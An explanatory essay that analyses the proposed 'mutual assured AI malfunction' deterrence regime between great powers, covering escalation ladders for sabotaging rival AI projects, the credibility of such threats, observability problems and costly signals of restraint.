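An AI company can refuse to supply a rival or take it to court, but a government could disable another country's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will threaten to do this. It calls the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt used to run Google.

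Most writers on the proposal imagine that the United States is ahead and China threatens to sabotage its AI project. China is then the defender and the United States the challenger, though the roles could be reversed. The defender wants to deter the challenger from trying to be the first to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

### The proposal

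Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could develop weapons that left other states at its mercy. If the state lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would fear for their survival in either case, so they would have reason to stop the project.

The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year.

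The alternatives seem worse to them. In a voluntary halt, each side would suspect the other of working in secret. A crash programme to build advanced AI first, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has suggested, would be easy to see from space and invite attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues set out five steps of escalation. The table's last column is an inference from how visible each step would be.

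| Step | Examples | What the target would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their devices | Nothing, if it goes well |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing models, spoiling training, making chips fail more often | That something has gone wrong |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling data centres or power plants, deleting code | That someone attacked it |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants | That someone attacked it, and usually who |
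| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening other assets | That it is close to war |

They think that missiles would probably be unnecessary but that nobody can currently protect a large data centre from them. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that attackers can spare ordinary AI services.

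Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotaging a rival state's AI project is pre-emption rather than retaliation. Sabotage can stop a project even if it deters nobody. The threat has failed once the challenger starts the project, and the defender then carries it out by sabotaging the work. The later move that this might deter is the next attempt at such a project.

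### If progress is gradual

Suppose the leading state can gain a 12-month lead by automating all its AI research, or a 3-month lead by a slower method that its rival tolerates. If sabotage wrecks the automated project, the state ends up 6 months behind. Automation gives the larger expected lead only if the chance of this is below one half.

A state that puts *p* at one in five expects to gain 8.4 months and goes ahead. Suppose its rival then wrecks the project, and the state raises *p* to two in three. The state now expects to gain nothing from a second attempt and does better with the slower method, so the threat that failed at first deters it from trying again.

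The answer changes if sabotage only slows the work. A state whose automated project would still produce an 8-month lead after an attack should continue even if it is certain to be attacked every time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes something similar in exercises where people play the governments in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both carried on at a slower pace. They treated sabotage much as the delivery firm treated the farmer's towing fee. These exercises are a limited sample, according to the essay.

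The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. MIRI says the worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The sabotage may have delayed the programme, but it did not deter Iran from continuing to enrich uranium.

### If the first to finish wins

If the first project to cross some line gains an overwhelming and permanent advantage, a defender that acts too late has no later move to deter. Everyone may learn whether the defender was bluffing, but too late to use the knowledge. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that crossed the line before the attack could also prevent it.

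If the defender stops the first attempt, there may be a second one to deter, but the defender has to stop every attempt the challenger makes. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, the chance of stopping five attempts in a row is only about 59 per cent. The defender therefore needs the first act of sabotage to persuade the challenger not to try again. That is unlikely if the challenger expects its rival to win the race as soon as it holds back, because *h*, the loss from holding back, is then very large.

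Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI development as it would if a rival sabotaged the programme. In the earlier formula, *h* then equals *c*, the loss from a fight, and (1 − *p*)*g* − *pc* is greater than −*c* whenever *p* is below 1, so the challenger should try even if it is almost certain to fail.

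Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defender can limit its threat to the most dangerous methods, such as intelligence recursion, to push the challenger towards safer ones. This is a good answer if the safer methods are worth having, as in the example with the 3-month lead, because the challenger then loses less by holding back, but it is a poor one if whoever finishes first takes everything.

The defender's threat may still be credible the first time, because a state that expects to be at its rival's mercy has a reason to fight besides reputation. An ordinary chain in the last town of the chain-store game has no such reason.

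### Which case is more likely

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the resulting products. Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that even very capable AI would let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons at once. The attacker could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys or other ways of delivering its bombs. If he is right, the losing side could still defend itself, and there would still be later moves to deter. However, Karl Mueller warns in another chapter that governments will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true.

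Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to disrupt the process. Their argument holds only if the race is slow enough for states to learn from several rounds of sabotage but still ends in one state's dominance, because a slower race would give states less reason to attack.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The third estimate bears most directly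 on whether carrying out the threat deters the next attempt, but all three are one researcher's judgement.

### Where is the line?

A challenger can respect a limit only if it knows where the limit is. MIRI points out that companies are automating AI research a little at a time, so no single step has to look like a violation of a limit on full automation. Improving a model's general programming ability also brings it closer to doing AI research, even if nobody intends this. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will do, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

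AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists more difficulties. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm, which may matter as much, is harder to detect. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost much less to develop than American rivals. A government might therefore miss a real breakthrough, or it might see chips meant for an ordinary cloud service, take them as a bid for dominance, and attack without cause. If both sides fear such an attack, each has a reason to strike first.

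Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because the state making the threat already needs inspections to know when to carry it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Governments can also keep discussing what they would tolerate. If that fails, Hendrycks and Khoja write, early escalations "act as a message that a line has been crossed".

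A challenger could discover the real limit by crossing it and suffering a small attack, and then stay within it. Delaney similarly suggests that gradual escalation could show Washington that China is serious, after many "final warnings" that came to little. But the challenger must realise that it was attacked and work out what provoked the attack.

### Attacks that nobody admits to

Covert sabotage makes both of these difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues think the unpredictability of training runs helps the saboteur, because a run that fails because of sabotage may look like bad luck.

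Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone is sabotaging its training run. Sabotage would spoil the run nine times out of ten, and ordinary faults would do so three times out of ten. If the run fails, the developer should raise its estimate only to 25 per cent. An open cyberattack would leave the developer in little doubt, but might start a wider conflict.

Even a developer that finds the sabotage may not know whether a foreign government, a criminal or a commercial competitor was responsible. It may also be unsure whether the attacker objected to automated research, wanted to steal the developer's work, or would have attacked whatever the developer did. Only an objection to automated research gives it a reason to change its methods. Other states learn even less if the developer does not disclose the attack.

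Hendrycks and Khoja say their proposal does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer no matter who is behind it. They are right that an anonymous attack can stop a project, and a series of unexplained failures might make developers more cautious. But an anonymous attack does little for the attacker's reputation, and it gives the developer no assurance that changing course will stop the attacks.

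### Hiding the next project

A state that has suffered one attack may make the next one harder by moving its computers underground or spreading training across many sites. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this reaction would still help the defender, because protection takes money and time away from research, and because a state that hardens its project while refusing to negotiate confirms that its intentions are hostile. The first point is reasonable, but the second is doubtful, because a state that only fears another attack has the same reason to protect itself.

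Hidden projects would also make it harder to see when a project crosses the line. The first attack could therefore raise the challenger's estimate of *p* while reducing the defender's actual ability to find and stop the next project. Egypt reacted in a comparable way to Israel's 1955 raid on Gaza, by seeking more weapons.

Mazarr recommends the opposite policy, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States disperses and protects its own so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to discourage attacks by making the American AI industry more resilient. If these measures succeeded, a threat of sabotage would be a much weaker deterrent, whatever the defender had done in the past.

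### Signals of restraint

The leading state could also try to remove its rivals' reason for sabotage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The leading state has to show that it would hold back even if it could win easily, whereas a defender normally tries to show that it would fight.

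They compare four kinds of costly signal, including the sunk costs and tied hands that Fearon described.

| Signal | When the state pays | Possible example | When it would restrain even an aggressive state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI obey such a pledge | Never by itself |
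| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that research for years | Never by itself |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment by keeping its promise | Chips held in another country | If the deposit is at least as large as the gain from domination |

Suppose the leading state would lose 20 in a war now, and an aggressive government there would gain 50 by dominating its rivals later. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 70, because it would also keep its chance to dominate. The leading state therefore cannot use sunk or instalment costs to show which kind of government it has, since an aggressive one would always accept higher costs.

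A penalty or deposit of 50 would make both kinds of government hold back, so the rival would not need to tell them apart. The rival could tell them apart only if an aggressive government would rather fight now than gain a decisive advantage and never use it. Such a government would refuse any pledge with a penalty of 70 or more.

Large enough penalties are hard to arrange. A state that dominated the world would have little to fear from foreign anger, and its own voters might not mind a broken promise to an enemy. Powerful AI might also make the state so rich that losing a deposit that seems huge today would no longer matter. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country outside American control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

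An aggressive government may also replace a restrained one. If the rival would lose 20 from a war and 200 from being dominated, it should attack once it puts the chance of domination above 10 per cent. However, Patell and Guest stress that a real rival would be unsure whether domination is possible at all. If it thinks there is an even chance that domination is possible, and an even chance that the United States would be the first to achieve the means, it can tolerate up to a 40 per cent chance that Washington would turn aggressive, so modest signals might be enough to keep it from attacking.

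The strongest reassurance would be to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably, and the United States would also have to prove it had no secret system without this restriction. Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust such promises from a rival. Patell and Guest's model ends as soon as the rival attacks, so it does not cover how a state could regain trust after a first round of sabotage. By then the state might have hidden the projects its rival wanted to inspect.

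In February 2026 Mazarr judged that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of mutual sabotage. American officials assumed their country was ahead and could stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr thought this could change if either side came to expect a sudden strategic defeat.
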